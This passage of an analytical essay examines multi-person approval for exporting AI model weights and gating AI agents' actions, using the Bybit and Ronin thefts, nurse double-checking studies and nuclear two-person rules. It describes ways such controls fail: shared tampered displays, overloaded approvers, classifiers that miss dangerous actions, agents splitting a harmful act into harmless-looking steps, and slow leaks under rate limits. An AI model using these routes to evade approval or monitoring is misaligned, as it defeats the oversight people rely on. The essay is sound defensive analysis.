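If an attacker has the illustrative 0.05 chance of compromising each key holder, the chance of defeating a three-of-six rule is 0.002. That figure applies only if the attacker has to compromise three people separately. At Bybit, one altered page deceived everyone who signed. Requiring all six signatures would not have helped if the other three key holders had used the same page.

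Zhou could also have checked the transaction on the separate hardware device he used to sign it. The device received the real transaction, but he said he didn't verify the details there, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers in general had approved the transaction without checking the full details on the hardware. It is unclear whether they would have understood those details. After the theft, Safe promised to make transactions easier to verify and called this a challenge for the whole industry, which suggests that the details are often hard to read.

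Bybit also used an AI system to detect suspicious withdrawals. A security researcher told Communications of the ACM that such systems look for unusual patterns, while a transaction obtained by deception can look normal. An AI reviewer would be more useful if it examined the exact transaction awaiting signature and could explain that signing it would hand over control of the wallet.

The same three signatures were enough to move money and to change who controlled the wallet. A waiting period for changes of control, like RAND's 24-hour wait for sensitive code, might have saved the ether by giving someone time to inspect the real transaction without using Safe's page. The hackers emptied the wallet within 13 blocks of the transaction, or about two and a half minutes. They restored the original web page two minutes after the transaction, so anyone who checked it later would have found nothing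 wrong.

### Five of nine keys at Ronin

Ronin is a payment network for the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, withdrawing money from Ronin to the Ethereum network required signatures from five of nine "validators", computers that confirm transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of them, so an attacker who broke into Sky Mavis should still have needed one more signature.

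The missing signature came from a validator run by a separate organization, the Axie DAO. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked the DAO for help. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022).

In March 2022, attackers deceived one Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to enter the company's systems. From there, they obtained all five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean groups and valued it at $620 million.

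If each of the nine keys had an independent 0.05 chance of being compromised, an attacker would have a 0.00003 chance of getting five or more. But one company's systems could produce five signatures, so if the chance of breaking into that company was also 0.05, the attacker's chance of success was 0.05, about 1,500 times higher.

Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators were slow to catch up with the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight, which makes theft harder but delays more likely. If each validator is unavailable with probability 0.1, a five-of-nine rule blocks withdrawals about 0.1% of the time and an eight-of-nine rule about 23% of the time.

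Sky Mavis named the small number of validators as the root cause. Ronin's *Back to Building* set a target of 21 validators within three months and more than 100 in the long run. More validators help only if an attacker has to break into them separately. If one company's systems could sign for 60 of 100 validators, a single break-in would still yield enough signatures to meet a threshold of 51.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and learned of the loss when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The validators were machines that signed withdrawals without a person reviewing each one, so no one could have noticed that the request was odd. Sky Mavis later planned to require human involvement for withdrawals of that size.

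### Nurses who hear the answer first

These thefts are examples of how approval can fail, but they don't show how often a second person catches a mistake. Hospitals have better data on this, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it.

A children's hospital in Sydney required independent checks for most medicines. The second nurse had to compare the medicine with the patient's chart and verify the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' records with the charts.

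The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but the nurses checked only 36 (1%) independently. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got what researchers call a "primed" check, in which one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

| Hospital policy | What the nurses did | Doses | Errors per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
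| Check required | Double-checked | 3,332 | 72 |
| Check required | Incomplete check or none | 231 | 71 |
| Check optional | Double-checked | 416 | 29 |
| Check optional | Incomplete check or none | 1,161 | 37 |

The error rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Most errors could have caused only minor harm. The researchers found no significant benefit from the required checks after adjusting for factors such as interruptions and the nurse's experience. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

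Optional checks were associated with 29% lower odds of an error. Perhaps nurses who asked for a check were unsure about something and paid more attention to the answer. But the researchers didn't assign the checks at random, so the difference may have another cause. Only seven of the optional checks were independent.

The study therefore couldn't test whether independent checks work. It found that nurses mostly did primed checks, even though a detailed policy required independent ones. These primed checks still took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each, or an estimated 133 hours a day across the hospital.

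Randomized trials give double-checking some support. In one hospital trial, it reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines, a fall of 29%. The trial must have used a very different way of counting errors from the Sydney study, but the relative change is still informative. In effect, the second nurse missed 71% of the errors that a single nurse let through. If the second nurse had independently caught 95% of them, the rate would have fallen to about 0.15.

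In another trial, researchers planted errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses from intensive care and emergency departments. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check found the errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check. Double-checking seems to have helped, although the trial was small and most pairs in both groups missed the errors. A poor second check can also be worse than none, because in some pairs the second nurse falsely reassured a colleague who had raised a concern.

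Emergencies make checking harder still. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports that nurses caught none of the 29 errors that they could still have caught at the double-check. In 14 cases, they checked the step that was wrong and missed the error.

A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors or harm compared with single-checking. Of its three good-quality studies, one found a significant benefit, one found none, and one reported only whether nurses had followed the rule. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* notes that most studies comparing the two methods also didn't define independent checking or measure how often it happened. The evidence is therefore stronger against primed checks than against independent ones.

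Surveys can't settle the matter either. *Medical error in neonatal units* covers 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Among units that double-checked the preparation of every drug, 27% reported at least five errors a year, compared with 38% of units that double-checked no drugs and 69% of those that double-checked only high-risk drugs. Checking high-risk drugs seems unlikely to make a unit less safe than checking nothing. Units that had more errors may have introduced checks in response, or units with checks may notice and report more errors.

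### What a shared fault does to the odds

Two approvers who each err independently with probability 0.05 both fail with probability 0.0025, as in the earlier two-of-two example. Now add a 0.02 chance of a shared fault, such as a tampered web page, that deceives them both. They can fail because of the shared fault or, when there is none, because each makes a separate mistake:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² = 0.02245

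This is nine times the figure for independent errors. With n approvers, the last term becomes 0.98 × 0.05ⁿ, which quickly approaches zero as n grows, but the 0.02 stays the same.

| Approvers who must all agree | Chance that all fail, independent errors only | With a 0.02 chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| Two | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| Three | 0.000125 | 0.0201 |
| Five | 0.0000003 | 0.0200 |

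Adding a third approver reduces the risk by about a tenth. Keeping two approvers but halving the chance of a shared fault reduces the risk by almost half, to 0.0125. Giving the two approvers displays from different suppliers could reduce it further. If each display has an independent 0.02 chance of showing its user the wrong thing, each approver fails with probability 0.069, and both fail with probability 0.069², or about 0.0048.

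An organization can look for shared faults by measuring how often one approver errs when the other does. If their errors are independent, this rate is 5% in this example. With the shared fault, it is 0.0225 / 0.069, or about a third.

To measure this, the organization could send its approvers false requests that they should refuse. It would need many, because even if the true chance of a joint failure is 0.0225, there is a 10% chance that 100 tests will produce none, and about a 1% chance that 200 will. The tests must also be able to trigger the fault. The altered code at Bybit was active only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, so tests with any other wallet would have found nothing.

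### What independence requires

**Separate displays and devices.** Even if Bybit's signers had come from three different companies, the altered page would have deceived them all. For a request to copy model weights, the second approver's screen should show the file and destination that the storage system will actually use, not the description the requester typed. It should get this information without relying on the requester's software. Zhou didn't use his hardware check, which suggests that approvers also need a reason to look at the second display. The system could, for example, require the approver to enter a code that identifies the destination and appears only on that display.

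Sky Mavis's four validators gave little more protection than one against a break-in at the company. An AI company should therefore count the separate organizations, managers and login systems an attacker would have to compromise, as well as the people who sign. It should also list everyone who can trigger a key holder's approval, including through old permissions that nobody revoked.

Two approvers can work for different employers but rely on the same software supplier, or use different software but report to the same boss. Being independent in one of these ways doesn't make up for not being independent in the other.

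An approver needs to understand a request well enough to recognize a bad one, and should form a view before hearing the expected answer. For example, a nurse can calculate a dose before seeing her colleague's figure. Similarly, an engineer who has to approve access to weights could read the fault report and decide what access the repair needs before seeing what her colleague requested.

Suppose one person makes a mistake 5% of the time, and hearing the expected answer makes a second person repeat that mistake 80% of the time. The chance that both fail is then 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, barely better than 0.05 for one person. Independent checks take longer, so an organization may have to require fewer checks to keep them independent.

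Approvers should face no penalty for refusing a request. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, reports that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Suppose two approvers each independently recognize 95% of harmful requests, but the second is afraid to refuse half of those she recognizes. She then approves 52.5% of harmful requests, and the chance that both approvers fail rises from 0.25% to about 2.6%.

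Careful checking can carry a penalty even when no boss imposes one. Zhao and colleagues also found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse discouraged proper checks. An approver whose own work piles up while she investigates a request has a reason to approve it. Managers can count the investigation as part of her job and protect her from the requester's complaints. They can also thank people who refuse a genuine request for a sensible reason, since employees will otherwise learn that only correct refusals are safe.

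### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Bybit and Ronin thefts attracted attention because they succeeded. Nobody knows how many attacks similar rules have stopped, so the two cases can't provide a general failure rate for multi-party authorization. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that multiple signatures no longer guarantee security if attackers can compromise the signers. That is true, but requiring several signatures may still stop many thieves who control only one account.

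The hospital studies do provide rates, but for honest mistakes rather than attacks. Nurses giving routine medicines resemble people who approve a long stream of AI agents' commands and refuse less often as the requests mount up. The nurses are less like executives who receive a few requests a year to copy a model's weights. Rarity alone may not make people careful, though. Zhou thought his transaction was routine even though he was moving a huge sum.

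Shared faults are also more dangerous when an attacker exploits them deliberately. A confusing label may mislead two nurses by accident, but the hackers who attacked Bybit chose a supplier whose page all the signers used and waited for a large transfer. The 0.02 in the calculation is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from a determined attacker. Once the attacker has found a fault that deceives every approver, the chance of failure on the chosen day may be close to 1.

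A company can replace stolen money more easily than it can restore the secrecy of stolen model weights. Bybit borrowed to cover its losses and kept paying out withdrawals, and Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors to help reimburse its users. The thefts also appeared on public ledgers, where outsiders could trace the money. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer without good monitoring might take much longer to notice than the six days it took Ronin.

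AI developers have one advantage over Bybit, whose signers handed over the whole wallet with one transaction. If hardware limits how fast weights can leave, a deceived approver may release only a small part of the file. The limit has to apply even when every signature is valid, and the people who approve copies must not be able to raise it through the web page they use for approvals.

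## Where the comparison with nuclear control holds and where it fails

AI companies share only some of the conditions under which the nuclear two-person rule works. Writers who have compared the two fields disagree about how much of nuclear practice AI companies should adopt.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on models that companies use internally, suggests that companies could borrow from the dual-control systems for nuclear weapons when restricting access to their most capable models. Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, has called for a "permissive action link for AI", meaning a safety technology that a country would want its rivals to use too. The original permissive action links are locks on nuclear weapons, and the United States shared them with the Soviet Union.

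Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, quote Matheny but think the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities. Intelligence agencies can often tell when a country moves reactors or centrifuges across a border, whereas a model file is easy to move unseen. AI development is also far more scattered. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into restraining what states do with AI. They cite as precedent a US–Soviet agreement that restricted how the two navies operated their warships at sea without limiting the ships themselves.

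*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The same differences consistently come up: AI is software, it changes fast, private companies lead its development, and governments don't agree on its dangers. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Most of the works deal with history, military strategy, international institutions or safety regulation, so they bear only indirectly on who should approve access to model weights or high-stakes AI actions.

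*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) collects fifty older ways of saying no, from the football referee to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile. It warns that all of them were designed for things slower than frontier AI, within one country, and for harm that could mostly be undone. The launch keys are an exception on the last point, since a nuclear strike can't be undone. This makes them a better model than most of the other 49 for protecting weights, which are also hard to recover once stolen.

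### Feature by feature

How well the nuclear rule transfers depends on the step that a company wants to control.

| Feature | Launching a nuclear missile | Exporting a full copy of the weights | Actions by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Almost none outside exercises | Few | Possibly thousands a day |
| Time to decide | Minutes to weeks | Hours or days | Often seconds |
| People with access | 90 officers on duty in US launch centres | At most 20 at RAND's level 3 | Potentially every employee who runs an agent |
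| Protected thing | Weapons that guards can count | A file that a thief can take while leaving the original | Any system the agent can reach |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | No | Sometimes |
| Whom the rule binds | Crews, but not the president | Staff, and executives only under stricter proposals | Agents, and users who can't switch the gate off |
| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Failure to retaliate | Usually a delay | Anything from a late payment to a failed defence |

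The rows on who is bound and on wrongful refusal need explanation. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) models a Minuteman launch as two decisions. The president alone decides whether to order the launch, and the two officers decide only whether to carry it out. Someone who approves a copy of the weights has a harder task than the officers, because she has to judge whether an employee's reason is good, not just whether an order is genuine. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates wants to extend the two-person rule to the president, so that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI companies also have to choose whether their chief executives need a second person's approval.

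AI companies can require more signatures than a missile force can, and wait longer for them, because a wrongful refusal does less harm. If a company wrongly refuses to copy its weights, it loses a few days of work, whereas a missile crew that wrongly refuses an order may leave an attack unanswered.

### Exporting a full copy

The comparison holds best for exports of the full weights. Staff rarely need to export them, and a legitimate export takes planning, so an approver can spend an hour on each request.

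Exporting weights is slow only if the company limits the transfer rate. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying them is trivial for someone with unthrottled access. At 10 gigabytes per second, a two-terabyte model takes a little over three minutes to copy. At 10 megabytes per second, it takes more than two days. At the slower rate, if someone discovers on the first evening that an intruder submitted the export request, the company can still stop the transfer before most of the file is copied.

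Exporting weights is more like moving a nuclear weapon than launching one, except that exporting makes a copy. When soldiers move a warhead to another bunker, the number of warheads stays the same, and guards who count them will notice if one is missing. Someone who steals a copy of the weights leaves the original in place, so the company has to rely on logs and network monitoring to detect the theft.

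Each approved copy also adds another site to guard. If each site independently has a 1% chance per year of having its copy stolen, ten sites have a 9.6% chance per year of at least one theft. Approvers should therefore ask both where the new copy is going and which old copies the company will delete.

The US National Security Agency is a closer precedent because it guards files. After Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013, the agency began requiring two authorized people to sign off on decisions about sensitive data and high-risk tasks. It also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and ran independent audits, so it evidently didn't expect two-person approval to be enough.

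### A model in constant use

Armed forces keep nuclear weapons in storage or on alert and hope never to fire them. An AI company uses its weights all day, on many machines at once, because the chips need them to produce every word of an answer. Requiring several people to approve exports of the weights doesn't control this use, including break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

Using a model can also reveal part of what the gate protects, so even a perfect gate on exports would leave a slower leak. Rivals can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, and researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. AI Frontiers quotes Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, contrasting model weights with cryptographic keys. He said decades of trial and error have shown that a machine can use a key 100 million times without revealing it, but in 2025 he knew of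 no reliable way to protect the weights of a model connected to the internet.

Besides dual control over access, *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests controls on use: limits on how often people and programs can query a model, permissions that expire, and a cap on the share of critical code that a model may write by itself. A company can enforce all three without asking two people to approve each use.

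### Twenty thousand requests a day

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes 20 gated actions a day. If two approvers each spend two minutes on every one of those 20,000 requests, the reviews take 80,000 minutes, or about 1,333 hours. The company would need 167 people reviewing requests for eight hours every day.

A large company could afford this. About 56 people would be reading requests at any moment, day and night, fewer than the 90 officers on duty in the Minuteman launch centres. But those officers almost never receive a real order, while each approver would have to judge 240 requests per shift. The number of approvers would also grow with the number of agents, reaching almost 17,000 for 100,000 agents.

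Overloaded approvers take shortcuts. Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, expect commanders who work with fast AI systems to bundle decisions, accept the AI's recommendations without proper scrutiny, or change its settings so that fewer decisions reach them. They quote a user of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who described spending 20 seconds on each target and feeling that they contributed nothing beyond a stamp of approval. Even if two approvers each spent only 20 seconds on a request, 20,000 requests a day would take 222 hours of their combined time.

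The company could instead gate fewer actions.

| Share of actions gated | Requests a day | Time for two approvers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 1,333 hours |
| One in 10 | 2,000 | 133 hours |
| One in 100 | 200 | 13 hours |
| One in 1,000 | 20 | 80 minutes |

Eighty minutes a day is easy to spare, but a person or program now has to pick the 20 actions, and the other 19,980 go ahead without review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which rules block some actions outright, allow others, and leave the rest for a person to decide. The paper calls the accuracy of this sorting critical.

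*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lists actions that may deserve human approval, such as permanently blocking a bank account, restarting a safety-critical industrial process or sending sensitive information outside the organization. A program can recognize most of these from the command. An edit to a configuration file is harder to classify, because the same kind of edit might fix a typo or give outsiders access to the network.

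If 10 of the 20,000 daily actions are dangerous, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones, approvers get about 29 requests a day. Reviewing them takes just under two hours, and one dangerous action gets through each day. A more sensitive classifier might flag 99% of dangerous actions and 2% of harmless ones. One dangerous action would then get through every ten days, but approvers would have about 410 requests and 27 hours of work a day. Even flawless approvers can't stop an action they never see, so the company has to guard the classifier as carefully as the approvals.

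### When two minutes is too long

Hiring more approvers would not solve the problem of speed. A gate holds an action until people answer, so the agent's speed doesn't matter for gated actions. But most actions will be ungated, and an agent that runs one command per second can run 120 while an approver spends two minutes reading one request. If the company relies on alerts about suspicious actions, the harm may be done before anyone opens the alert.

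Shorter reviews don't help much. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, imagines an officer who has time to read an AI system's 94 percent confidence score before she authorizes a strike, but not to ask about the remaining six percent. The system logs her approval, although she was involved "in name only". A second officer with the same few seconds would add very little protection, even though the log would show two approvals.

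Waiting for approval can also make a defence fail. If an intruder is copying files at 100 megabytes per second, they can take another 24 gigabytes during a four-minute approval. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that human review can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage when the other side operates at machine speed. Defensive agents that can cut connections without approval would avoid this delay, but an attacker could fake an intrusion to trick them into disconnecting a hospital.

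Nuclear forces also have only minutes to decide if enemy missiles are already in the air, though in other cases they have days or weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. They save time by preparing plans and codes in advance.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to move the decision earlier in AI too. If a system acts faster than people can respond, they treat letting it run as an irreversible decision that nobody should take unless two people approve it beforehand. This gives the approvers time to think, but they have to foresee what the system might do, which is much harder for a general-purpose agent than for a missile with a chosen target.

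Approvers also need independent information to check a request against. In 1980, US computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews went to their stations. People found the error by comparing different warning systems, as *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) recounts in its case for keeping humans in control. An approver who has only the agent's own report can't make that comparison and could miss a false statement even after reading carefully.

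### Harmless steps that add up

Some harmful acts consist entirely of steps that a careful person would approve. On Monday, an agent asks to create a storage account for a project with an outside supplier. On Tuesday, it asks to copy the customer database there as a backup. On Wednesday, it asks to add payment details to the database so that the accounts department has everything in one place. On Thursday, it asks to give the supplier access to the storage account. If a different pair of approvers reviews each request, each pair may find a good reason to say yes, and together their approvals would give the supplier every customer's payment details.

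Counting helps when the steps are alike, as when an agent splits one large payment into many small ones, but the four storage requests have no common total. People cannot feasibly compare every action with every other either, since 20,000 actions form almost 200 million pairs. Several agents could also divide the steps among themselves, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

A missile launch also consists of separate steps, but engineers designed the sequence and know which combinations are dangerous. The Air Force can therefore forbid a courier team from carrying certain codes and devices together. Nobody can write a complete list of dangerous combinations for an AI agent that can use thousands of tools.

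Splitting an action into smaller steps is easier to control when the company knows what result it wants to prevent. Every way of stealing weights over a network ends with data leaving the network, so a limit on total outflow works even if nobody understands the individual steps, as long as it covers all agents and employees together.

### What the proposed answers give up

The company could ask people to approve plans and budgets instead of individual steps. A plan might let an agent use three named systems and spend up to €500 before Friday. If each of the 1,000 agents needs one plan a week, and two approvers spend 15 minutes each on it, the work comes to 100 hours per working day, less than a tenth of the original load. Both approvers also see the whole task, so they have a better chance of noticing when steps that are harmless individually add up to something harmful.

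An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point similarly argues that commanders can't confidently deploy an autonomous system unless they can limit in advance what it does, which targets it acts against and how humans are involved. For companies, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date.

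Hill and Gerras warn that people who bundle decisions hand control of the smaller ones to the AI, even if the organization still claims that a human decides. A company that limits each agent's spending also needs a limit on the total, because 1,000 agents that may each spend €500 can together lose €500,000 without breaking a rule.

A delay with a right of veto, like RAND's 24-hour wait for sensitive code, lets an action go ahead unless someone objects. This saves approvals but treats silence as consent. Ten people who spend two minutes on each action can read 2,400 of the 20,000 in a working day, and the other 88% go ahead unread. The delay also makes agents useless for urgent work, but shortening it can make the veto worthless. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2003 case in which the operators of a missile-defence system had one minute to override it but trusted it,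 and it shot down a British aircraft. A long delay suits a few important changes that can wait, such as new rules for the classifier.

Rate limits restrict the damage even if an attacker has deceived or bribed every approver. But they slow the company down at busy times, and a patient thief can stay below them. They also don't help when a single action is enough, since an agent limited to deleting one database a day can still delete the most important one. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite as a model a related safeguard used by stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a preset level. An AI company could similarly halt its agents if they suddenly made far more payments than usual, but this would sometimes interrupt honest work on a busy day.

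Reviewing only a sample of actions means that some harmful ones will be missed. If two approvers review a random 1% of the 20,000 actions, they need about 13 hours a day, and a single harmful action has a 99% chance of being missed. An agent that repeats the action 100 times has a 63% chance of being caught at least once, and one that repeats it 300 times has a 95% chance. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect repeated harmful behaviour but a poor defence against a single irreversible act.

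Reviewing a sample can show how well an automatic filter works. Thiergart and colleagues require people to review either all the incoming data that a filter has quarantined or a sample large enough to test the filter. For agents, a company should also sample the actions that its classifier let through, because the dangerous ones it missed will be among them.

Under default refusal, an unanswered request fails. In the workflow from *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, the system ends the action or keeps it on hold when a request times out. An attacker therefore can't get an action approved by flooding the approvers with requests, but can halt the company's work that way. An approver can also halt work by ignoring requests. Frustrated employees may respond by granting broad standing permissions, as many users of Claude Code did. Default refusal is easiest to justify for exports of weights,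 where a delay does little harm.

A company can combine budgets, rate limits and an approval system, since they fail in different ways. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) uses a nuclear accident to argue for such layers of defence. In January 1961, a US bomber broke up in flight and released two nuclear bombs, and one began its detonation process. Of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective. The fourth may have prevented a nuclear explosion on US soil. An AI company could likewise lose all three of its measures in one break-in if they run on the same server.
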